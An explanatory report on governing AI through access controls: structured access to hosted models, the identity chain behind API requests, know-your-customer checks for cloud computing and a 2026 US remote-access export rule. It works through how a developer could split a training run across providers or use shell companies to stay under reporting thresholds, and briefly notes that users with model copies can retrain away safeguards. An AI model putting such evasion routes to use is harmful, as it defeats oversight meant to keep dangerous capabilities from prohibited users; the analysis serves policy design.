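# Access controls on computing power and AI models as a tool of governance

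## Where access to an AI model can be granted or refused

An access control is a rule about who or what may use a resource, together with the mechanism that applies it. Email passwords and server room locks are everyday examples. In AI governance, the resources are AI models and the specialised chips that advanced models need. Companies have restricted access to models since at least 2020, when OpenAI let only approved users send requests to its language model GPT-3. The US government started with hardware, prohibiting the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations in October 2022. Two early works set out the reasoning behind such measures. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) deals with access to models, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) deals mainly with access to chips.

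A trained model is a file of model weights, the numbers that determine what output follows from a given input. A large language model has billions of them. Developers train a model by running a huge body of text or other data through it on thousands of chips and adjusting the weights step by step to improve its predictions. In serving, also called inference, an operator then loads the trained weights onto chips and uses them to compute answers to users' requests.

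Training a model takes far more computing than answering a single request, but there are so many requests that serving them takes most AI computing. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, that serving made up 90 percent of its workload. They also estimate that running one copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Someone who stole the model file could therefore run it on a modest number of machines without paying to train it.

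### Four control points

Someone can refuse access at the chip, at the rented cluster, at the weights or at the model's interface.

Control of the chip is the most physical of these. A government can ban its sale, and whoever possesses it can keep everyone else off it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. But most developers, including those of the most capable models, rent computing power in someone else's data centre. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the computing power they use. The cloud company can therefore turn a customer away, cap the customer's usage or end the contract. Renting can also undermine a sales ban, because a firm that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one abroad. One proposed remedy is know-your-customer checks, a duty taken from banking to establish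 who a customer is.

A developer can keep the file containing a model's weights on guarded servers or hand out copies. An open-weight model is one whose file anyone can download. If the developer keeps the file, outsiders use the model through a web page or an API (application programming interface), an address to which other programs send requests. The operator can then decide who may send requests, how many and for what purpose.

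Shevlane called this last arrangement "structured access". He viewed a model as both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use. A developer can let people use the tool while withholding the information, but this requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. They can be technical, such as a filter on outputs, or procedural, such as vetting applicants and then monitoring what they do. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model to remove the filter, or from collecting enough of its answers to train an imitation. Use controls do little without them, because a user who has a copy of the model can remove its safeguards. Shevlane thought developers could build structured access into software on a user's own machine, but he called it an uphill struggle.

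### The vocabulary of checking

Four terms recur in descriptions of how computer systems grant or refuse access. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines most of them.

Authentication is checking that a person or program is who or what it claims to be. An employee who types a password and then confirms the sign-in on a phone has authenticated. Authorization is deciding what that person or program may do. The same employee may be allowed to open the company's AI assistant but not the payroll. A credential ties an identity to the means of proving it. A digital certificate is a standard example, and engineers also use the word more loosely for an API key, the long secret string that a program sends with each request.

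Authentication shows only that someone controls the password or device that belongs to an account, so a person who borrows a colleague's login and phone will pass. Checking that the account's owner is really the person named on it is a separate step, which NIST calls identity proofing. It usually involves documents such as a driver's licence.

Attestation here means a signed report from hardware stating what the hardware is and what software it is running. It does for machines roughly what authentication does for people. *RFC 9334*, an architecture document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, divides the work between three roles. An "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" checks the evidence against a policy, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine. In one of its examples, a bank's system will not transact with another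 system unless that system is known to be in a good state. The same procedure lets a developer release model weights only to an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment that the machine's operator cannot read.

### One request, several strangers

Suppose an employee of an insurance company asks an AI assistant in the company's internal portal to summarise a claim. A software vendor supplies the assistant and buys access to the model from a cloud reseller such as Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers.

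The employee signs in to the portal, and the insurer checks the password and the employee's role. The portal forwards the question to the vendor, using the insurer's credential. The vendor adds its own instructions and sends the whole text to the reseller, using its own credential. The reseller passes it to the servers that hold the weights. Each party authenticates only the one directly before it, so only the insurer has authenticated the employee.

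| Party | Whom it authenticates | What it knows about the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The employee | Name, job, sign-in history, usually citizenship or right to work |
| Software vendor | The employer | Which company the request came from; a user number or work email if the employer passes one on |
| Cloud reseller | The vendor | The text of the request; a user identifier if the vendor adds one |
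| Model developer | The reseller, if the request reaches the developer's own servers | At most an identifier or other details that the earlier parties chose to send |

The text itself can identify the employee, for instance through an email signature. Otherwise, parties further from the employee know only what those closer pass on, and the developers ask for little. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that business customers attach a "safety identifier" for each end user. The customer creates it by hashing a username or email address, which means using a function that always turns the same input into the same scrambled string. Anthropic has a similar optional field and tells customers not to include names, email addresses or phone numbers in it.

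Such an identifier lets a developer recognise a returning user and cut off only that user. OpenRouter, a reseller that forwards requests to many providers, warns that without one, all of a customer's users share a single identity upstream, so a block triggered by one user can affect the whole account. But a developer cannot learn a user's nationality, employer or intentions from a scrambled string. With user profiles, a trial feature from Anthropic, a request can include the number of a profile that has fields for the end customer's country and hashed email address, and that can record a "trust grant" for cyber work. The accuracy of the country field depends on whoever filled it in.

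On Bedrock, the developer is even further removed from customers' use of its model. Amazon runs the models in its own accounts, and AWS's *Data protection* page explains that developers cannot enter those accounts and so cannot read logs, prompts or answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was briefly an exception. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, for 30 days' storage and human review. AWS's *Data retention* page now states that for Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days and may review it, and that Anthropic does not receive it.

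Metadata, the details sent with a request, may be treated differently. ConductAtlas (2026), a record of changes to companies' terms, lists an AWS amendment of 16 June that lets AWS notify Anthropic of metadata in requests to Anthropic's models. Anthropic's request format puts the user identifier under "metadata", so the amendment may well cover it.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page says that when AWS suspects abuse, it emails the address on the AWS account and can suspend the account if the answer is unsatisfactory. In the insurance example, that address belongs to the vendor, so AWS could stop the employee only by suspending the vendor's account or by asking the vendor to identify the employee.

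### Why governments reach for this lever

Sastry and colleagues compared computing power with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and found it the easiest to govern. Large clusters are hard to hide. By their figures, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a leading model at the time, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, and a large data centre can cost several billion dollars. Chips can be counted and rated by the operations they perform each second, whereas there is no good unit for talent. Computing capacity that one person is using is also unavailable to others, whereas any number of people can use a published algorithm at once. The US government tried to restrict access to one such algorithm, the RSA encryption method, in the 1970s and failed.

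The paper acknowledges a gap in this argument. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not which models run inside it. To find that out, a government needs the owner's records, and therefore the owner's cooperation.

A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power, which makes it easier to regulate. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate does not capture every chip, and it measures ownership rather than use. Some of those chips rank advertisements or serve cloud customers. The supply chain is even more concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, reports that a single firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the chips that do the intensive calculations, and that three firms share the market for the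 fast memory used with them. All five big owners are American, so the US government can reach most of the world's AI hardware through companies under its jurisdiction.

The other attraction of hosted access is that the operator can withdraw it. Shevlane pointed out that a developer who has shared a file can neither take it back nor stop the recipient from passing it on, and that this matters because nobody can forecast all of a technology's uses at release. Holding back part of the release does not help much. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could do nothing with the model as published, but those who found a substitute for the missing code online had full use of it. With a hosted model, the operator can close one account or retire one capability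 and leave the rest running.

It is less certain how long controls on chips will remain effective. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability, and better chips make that power cheaper. Sastry and colleagues still expected the most capable models to keep needing more computing power, so that only a few developers, whom governments can regulate, would be able to build them. If they are right, controls on chips can continue to restrict access to the most capable models of the day, but will eventually stop restricting access to any particular capability. For a danger that appears at a fixed level of ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, the controls do little more than delay it. They may not restrict small specialised models even at the start.

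### Who holds the lever

The main objection is that controls that shut out dangerous users can also shut out competitors, critics and foreigners. Sastry and colleagues warned that companies might capture the regulator, that a remote off-switch for chips would attract attackers, and that central control over a vital resource has historically helped governments suppress dissent. They also did not want cloud companies to make the decisions alone, because a company that earns money from each customer has a reason to admit too many. But a government that made the decisions could abuse that power too.

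Shevlane replied that structured access need not leave developers in charge, because governments or independent bodies can set the rules for them. He also doubted that giving everyone a copy of the technology spreads power. A person with a copy gains the freedom to use the technology but no say over how others use it, and the people best placed to exploit it often have power already. He compared this with handcuffs, whose wide availability has mostly helped the police, since they have the legal authority to use them.

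The second reply is a good answer to the claim that open release is democratic in itself. It is a weaker one for a hospital or ministry that mainly fears being cut off, because a copy of the model on its own machines would protect it. That fear has grown among governments outside the United States and China, and the US order of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from two Claude models gave them a concrete example. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* reported in September 2026 that the United States and China together control 90 percent of global computing power. That week the French president, Emmanuel Macron, invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool their computing resources to depend less on either country.

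Sastry and colleagues proposed to limit these risks mainly by keeping controls narrow. They would exclude small-scale and consumer computing, build in legal safeguards and periodically review the list of controlled technology. The review is probably the most important of these measures. A threshold that covers only a few very large customers when a government sets it will cover much of the industry a few years later, because everyone uses more computing power.

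## Know-your-customer checks for rented computing power

In 2023 Chinese companies could rent the top Nvidia AI chips that US export rules barred them from buying. The rules covered shipments, and renting out computing power involves no shipment to the user. The Commerce Department had advised cloud companies that the rules did not cover such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing. American cloud companies also had no duty to find out who their customers were.

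Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed closing this gap with know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Microsoft had called for something similar that May, and a 2021 presidential order had already provided for identity checks on foreign cloud customers as a defence against hackers, but their paper was the first to work out the idea in detail for AI. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because they thought American cloud companies would lose business and China would be pushed to build its own capacity. They preferred to monitor the largest users and refuse service to particular ones.

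### The scheme, step by step

The scheme starts with a threshold for the total number of operations (the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs). Providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of roughly the number used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models at the time. GPT-4's training had cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of customers would reach the threshold. The government would revise it regularly, lowering it as algorithms improved or raising it if society became better at handling the risks.

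Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, high enough to exclude every model that existed at the time. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) accepted that threshold and calculated what it would take to reach it. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they assumed that a training run achieves 40 percent of that. Reaching the threshold would then take about 69 million chip-hours, or 48,000 chips running for 60 days. At $5 per chip-hour, that would cost about $350 million.

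A provider would have to identify any customer about to cross the threshold. It would collect the company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. For senior staff and the people who ultimately own or control the company (its beneficial owners), it would collect names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. It would check all this against government registries. It would also ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it.

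The provider would report such a customer to the government only if the customer matched an official "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim's suggested warning signs include strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing power than the most advanced models need. Another is being on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. They wanted the same licence requirement to apply to renting computing power above the threshold.

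The provider would keep a running count for customers who do not know in advance how much they will use, with warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached 100 percent without completing the checks would lose access.

A cloud provider can close a customer's account, whereas a company that sells chips cannot call back a chip that has gone abroad or stop the buyer from adding it to a military cluster. But closing an account does not recover model weights that the customer has already downloaded, so the provider has to act before or during the training run.

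Egan and Heim modelled the scheme on the rules for banks, which must also monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Such a scheme can fail if regulators do not enforce it or customers evade it. For more than a decade, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the US Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers split larger sums across accounts or days, a practice called structuring that US law now treats as a crime. Banking also has an international body, the Financial Action Task Force, that sets common standards and names countries that fall short, but computing has no equivalent.

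### What a provider can see

Billing records show which chips a customer rented and for how long. A provider can use them to calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed, but not how the customer divided those operations among different tasks. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the training run, so a large bill does not prove that the customer trained a large model.

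Network traffic helps providers tell whether a customer is training a model or serving one to users. Heim and Egan explain that training involves thousands of chips that regularly exchange updates, so traffic inside the cluster is heavy and follows a repeating pattern, while little traffic leaves it. A cluster that serves a model sends a steady stream of answers to many internet addresses, and demand may dip at night. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues concluded that providers could probably use data they already have to classify workloads as well as measure them, but that customers might find ways to disguise their workloads.

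The purpose of a workload is much harder to establish. A training run may look the same from outside whether the model will translate novels or find flaws in software. Heim and colleagues found that providers cannot currently verify what data a customer trains on, or whether it has run a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. Customers can state a purpose on a form, but providers can do little to check it. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing the customer's data.

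A provider knows only its direct customers, so its records do not name the companies that rent chips through a reseller. Egan and Heim propose that providers ask customers about subletting, but the reliability of a reseller's answer depends on how well it checks its own customers.

### One job, three providers

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 20 percent above the threshold, without going through any checks. It rents 48,000 H100s from provider A for 27 days, copies the partly trained weights to provider B, continues there for 24 days and finishes with 21 days at provider C. Heim and Egan's assumptions about speed and price give these figures:

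| Provider | Days | Chip-hours | Cost | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 31 million | $156 million | 45% |
| B | 24 | 28 million | $138 million | 40% |
| C | 21 | 24 million | $121 million | 35% |
| Total | 72 | 83 million | $415 million | 120% |

The developer does not even trigger the 50 percent warning. Each provider knows it has a very large customer, because anyone renting 48,000 chips talks to the sales team, but the developer's usage at each provider is below the threshold. Only someone who adds up the three bills can discover that its total usage is above it.

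Heim and Egan thought the need for large clusters with fast links between the chips would limit such evasion. This need makes it hard to run one training job at three sites at once. It is less of an obstacle here, because the developer uses one cluster at a time and only has to move files from one to the next.

They proposed that providers share information with each other about customers approaching the threshold, perhaps through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. Providers would also tell the Commerce Department every six months how much computing power they had contracted to each region.

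In the example, the first measure would fail if "approaching" meant above 50 percent of the threshold. The second might show a rise in one region but would not identify the developer. To do that, providers would have to share the names of all customers above about a third of the threshold, or a lower figure if the developer used more providers. They would also have to match customers by owner, because the developer could open each account through a different shell company.

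Antitrust law may restrict what competing providers can tell each other. Egan and Heim asked for official guidance and pointed out that US authorities had already accepted the sharing of cybersecurity threat information. The problem would ease if providers reported only to the government, which could then combine the reports.

### The US proposal of 2024

The US government's own version of these checks began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers to attack American targets and moving quickly to new ones, which made them hard to trace. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers. SC Media's *Last-minute Trump order adds new security regulation to cloud providers* reported a deadline of 180 days, but Commerce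 took three years to publish a proposed rule.

Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require a report whenever a foreign person rented American computing power to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It also extended identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, combined the two orders in one proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Every provider would collect at least a customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and the IP addresses used to access the account. Providers would identify anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it in the same way. If the customer or one of these people was foreign, the provider would also have to use documents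 or other evidence to form a "reasonable belief" that the stated identity was true. Each provider would set its own procedures, including when to refuse or close an account it could not verify.

Egan and Heim wanted thorough checks on a few very large customers, whether American or foreign. Commerce's proposal called for lighter checks on every foreign customer, including users of free trials, and used its technical test of a model's size and abilities only for the AI training reports. Its definition of rented computing included proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers. But it did not require providers to verify or report an American company training a frontier model. Heim and colleagues recommended adding domestic customers at that scale.

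The breadth of the proposal explains much of the opposition. The trade group i2Coalition (2024) told Commerce that it had "grave concerns" about the effects on a wide range of internet companies and on users who value their privacy. Commerce had already left out national identity numbers as too burdensome, and argued that many providers collected the rest anyway. On privacy, Heim and Egan argued that billing data and similar measures are enough to find the customers who matter. This defends their own scheme well but not Commerce's, which would have required providers to collect details from all customers, including Americans, to find out which were foreign.

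The dispute over cost is similar. Heim and Egan acknowledged that financial-crime compliance cost companies in the United States and Canada an estimated $56.7 billion in 2022. But banks check every customer, whereas a threshold of 10²⁶ operations affects only companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. Commerce's proposal was not limited to such companies, but it offered small providers some relief. They could fit the checks to their size and risks, American resellers could adopt their supplier's procedures, and companies with good safeguards against abuse could apply for an exemption.

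The replies are weakest on the risk that customers move abroad. Heim and Egan expected data-protection laws and the delays of using distant servers to stop some customers from moving for a time. American companies also owned most of the large data centres. But Heim and Egan accepted that if the United States acted alone, developers would eventually look for less regulated countries, and American providers might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners. They proposed agreeing common rules with the EU, the UK, Japan and other countries with many data centres, if necessary by threatening to withhold chips. The Commerce Department's proposal also left room for customers to move abroad, because it did not count the foreign subsidiaries of American providers as American providers.

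Commerce appears never to have finalised the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists it as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the AI training reports, but left the 2021 order in place. Commerce could still revive the rule, though its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year does not include it among the agency's three most important planned actions.

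### A condition on chip exports

The US has introduced customer checks through export controls. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department told exporters to treat it as a red flag if a cloud provider wanted to use their chips to train models for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

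The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, made customer checks a licence condition. The Commerce Department previously presumed it would refuse applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It now considers them case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a limit.

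To qualify, the exporter must show that the buyer will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to stop prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. These parties include military and military-intelligence users and organisations on the Entity List. The exporter must describe the procedures to Commerce and list any intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips must also agree not to transfer model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without Commerce's permission. This last condition addresses the risk that a model spreads after it has been trained, which cutting off an account does not address.

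Enforcing these conditions will be difficult. The buyer in China checks its own customers, and the exporter vouches for those checks. Commerce says it will routinely confirm the exporter's statements. The rule requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips before export, but it doesn't require anyone independent to examine the buyer's customer checks. If the buyer gives a prohibited user access, Commerce can refuse the next licence, but it cannot close that user's account. Egan and Heim argued for renting mainly because an American provider could close such an account.

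In November 2026, Commerce extended customer checks to data centres worldwide through its remote-access rule. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it clearer authority, had not yet been enacted. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must now keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, and a data centre's failure to provide enough information is a red flag.

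## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

Since 2009 the Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites further opinions from 2011 and 2014. Cloud companies have based their compliance on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

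The advice became far more important after the October 2022 ban on chip sales to China, because the ban did not cover renting them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s, the Nvidia generation after the H100. Many such contracts run for five to seven years. As of May 2026, Carnegie regarded these arrangements as legal.

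Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, became the best-known example. It provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. According to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), it is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, which would break US law. Providing remote access and diverting chips are hard to tell apart without checking whether the chips are still in the data centres, because in both cases chips go to Southeast Asia and Chinese companies end up using them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned days before the new rule amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

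Nobody has an exact count of the chips that Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's AI computing power by more than 60 percent. IAPS estimates that a 60 percent increase would take 670,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same total performance). Rented chips would then provide about 37 percent of China's AI computing power. The figure of 670,000 comes from reports of what Chinese companies may be renting, so the true share could be quite different.

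### What needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026. It took effect when it was published three days later. It is an "interim final" rule, so it binds companies while the agency takes comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The announcement in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

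The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips or servers to a foreign data centre if the shipper knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies (called "covered companies" below). These have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo (the D:5 countries), which include China, Russia and Iran. For example, a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore is a covered company.

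The requirement continues after delivery. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives the example of a chip that an operator installs legally abroad and never moves. If a customer in a restricted country later starts renting it, the operator may need a licence. This is because Commerce treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer", a word that normally describes goods changing hands within a foreign country. Exporters who ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this.

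Many of the chips and servers are made outside the United States. Commerce claims authority over them through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain foreign products made with American technology. According to National Law Review, a controlled chip remains controlled when a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

The rule allows renting with a licence. Commerce will consider applications case by case, whereas its default is to refuse most direct sales of advanced chips to covered companies, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The effect on Chinese AI developers therefore depends on how many licences Commerce grants. Commerce can also write to a company to require a licence for particular shipments it considers risky.

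Data centres that already serve covered companies on a "significant" scale must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so; applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant", though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the same 12 million TPP. Operators who fail to get a licence face restrictions on future exports to them. That is a serious threat to a company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much less so to one that already has the chips it needs.

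### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is its maximum number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so 757 H100s are below the threshold and 758 are above it. Another briefing in National Law Review (2026) makes the same calculation for other hardware:

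| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Such a cluster's maximum speed would be 12 million divided by 16, or 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10¹⁷) 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, the share Heim and Egan assumed, it could perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ in 90 days of training. At their price of $5 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s for 90 days would cost about $8 million.

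This is far too little to train a frontier model. Developers seldom publish figures for their largest training runs, but Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is more than 200 times as many, and the cluster would need over fifty years to perform them. Leading models at the end of 2026 have probably taken even more.

The cluster could still train a useful model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for any one piece of text), and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, for a total of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster at the threshold could perform these in a little over four months, or faster with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at twice the speed.

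A threshold this low makes more sense as a control on uses other than training a frontier model from scratch. A cluster of 758 chips could run enough copies of a finished model to serve many users or operate many automated agents. It could also adapt an existing model to a new purpose.

But the limit is lower than it needs to be to cover the largest known deals. Tencent's 15,000 B200s come to 540 million TPP, 45 times the limit, so Commerce could have set the limit ten times higher and still included them. The lower limit mainly adds medium-sized customers, some of whom will be ordinary businesses. Its advantage is that a company trying to stay below it has to split its work among many more data centres.

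A cluster of this size is also easy to overlook. According to Sastry and colleagues' figures, 758 H100s draw about one megawatt before cooling, whereas in May 2025 Commerce told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Unlike a large cluster, a few racks in an ordinary data centre are easy to hide, so Commerce has to rely on customer records. It will also need to revisit the limit as chips improve, since four of Nvidia's newer racks can already exceed it.

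### Checking the customer's customers

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell servers to a data centre in Osaka. The operator already rents 500 H200s to a Singapore start-up whose parent company is in Shanghai. A British firm rents another 300 and uses them to train a model for a client in Shenzhen. Each customer is below the threshold on its own, but the rule counts all covered companies' access together. The total is 800 chips, or 12.7 million TPP, so the manufacturer needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of these arrangements.

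The British firm's chips count because the rule applies to computing power provided "to or for" a covered company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes Commerce's explanation that this includes access for a customer elsewhere who trains AI models for a covered company or provides models to one. Including customers who provide models could make the rule much broader, because selling access to a model may count as "providing" it. The rule could then apply to chips that a European developer rents in Ireland if the developer sells a Chinese company's subsidiary access to its model.

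The manufacturer deals with neither customer and would ordinarily know nothing about them. The rule requires it to obtain information about the operator's customer checks and be able to give it to Commerce. The checks must establish whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. Commerce wants to stop covered companies from escaping the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary. The wording that Holland & Knight quotes has no minimum stake, whereas Commerce's 2024 proposal for customer checks covered owners of 25 percent or more.

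"Knowledge" in export law already includes awareness that something is highly probable. The new rule also presumes that the exporter knows about the restricted use if the data centre refuses to provide enough information, or cannot, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. An operator may have an innocent reason for not answering, such as a confidentiality clause in the British firm's contract, but the manufacturer would still have to get an answer, apply for a licence or give up the sale.

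This presumption is probably the rule's most effective part. An exporter who asked few questions used to have a good defence, and now the lack of answers blocks the sale. The presumption also gives data centres a commercial reason to investigate their customers. But the manufacturer is examining someone else's paperwork, and a shell company with convincing documents could pass both sets of checks.

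The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. Linked data centers are separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", and a digital connection between them is enough. A cloud company that moves jobs automatically between Tokyo and Osaka would have to count both sites.

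A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, giving it 7,000 while every provider stayed below the limit. The rule does not require anyone to add up the ten accounts, which was also the weakness of the earlier know-your-customer schemes. The company would struggle to train one model across all ten sites, and connecting them might make them "linked". Serving a finished model would be much easier to divide, since each site can hold its own copies and answer its own share of the requests.

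### Five countries and the exclusions

A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Commerce sees a heightened risk in these countries of diversion, the offence Megaspeed is suspected of, and it can add other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that if a country tolerates evasion, Commerce may also respond with import restrictions or by putting companies on the Entity List.

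American companies do not need this licence for their own facilities in the five countries, provided that the supplier sends Commerce a monthly report listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. The exemption does not cover remote access, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to covered companies. The United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement. Since July 2026 its government and certain approved companies can receive AI chips without a licence, and Commerce presumes that it will approve applications from others.

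The rule's text does not cover data centres in the United States. A chip that stays in the country is not exported, so Commerce has no export to license. The Carnegie Endowment points out that even a sale to a foreign company's American subsidiary is a domestic sale. A Chinese company that loses its contract in Japan could therefore look for the same type of chip in Texas, where the rule does not require the data centre to find out who owns the customer.

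There may be some logic to this gap. Carnegie suggested that the government had left cloud access open partly because it helped the government see what Chinese companies were doing and gave it some leverage over them. Both benefits are greater when the chips are in the United States. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the aim of denying Chinese developers the computing power. If American data centres have room for these customers, the rule may affect where they rent computing power more than how much they rent.

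The other exclusion is for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses which products to show a shopper or which videos to show a social media user. The system may only rank, filter or suggest, and the exporter must file a report. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify.

This exclusion spares a large and fairly harmless business, but applying it requires knowing what customers do with their chips. The same machines can rank videos one week and train a language model the next. Billing records would look identical, and even network traffic might not reveal the change, because video ranking can also involve training, and recommender systems increasingly use the same techniques as language models.

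### Whether the law already forbade it

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued in October 2023 and effective from 17 November, required a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule did not mention renting chips, and many companies understood it to cover chips that a Chinese company would itself receive.

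Commerce now says that "for" always had a wider meaning. In the introduction to the new rule, it says the 2023 requirement also applied if a covered company bought the chips indirectly, or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, using more than 50 percent of the centre's total computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement under this reading to report themselves. National Law Review's longer briefing is sarcastic about the idea that a prohibition had existed for three years without the industry noticing.

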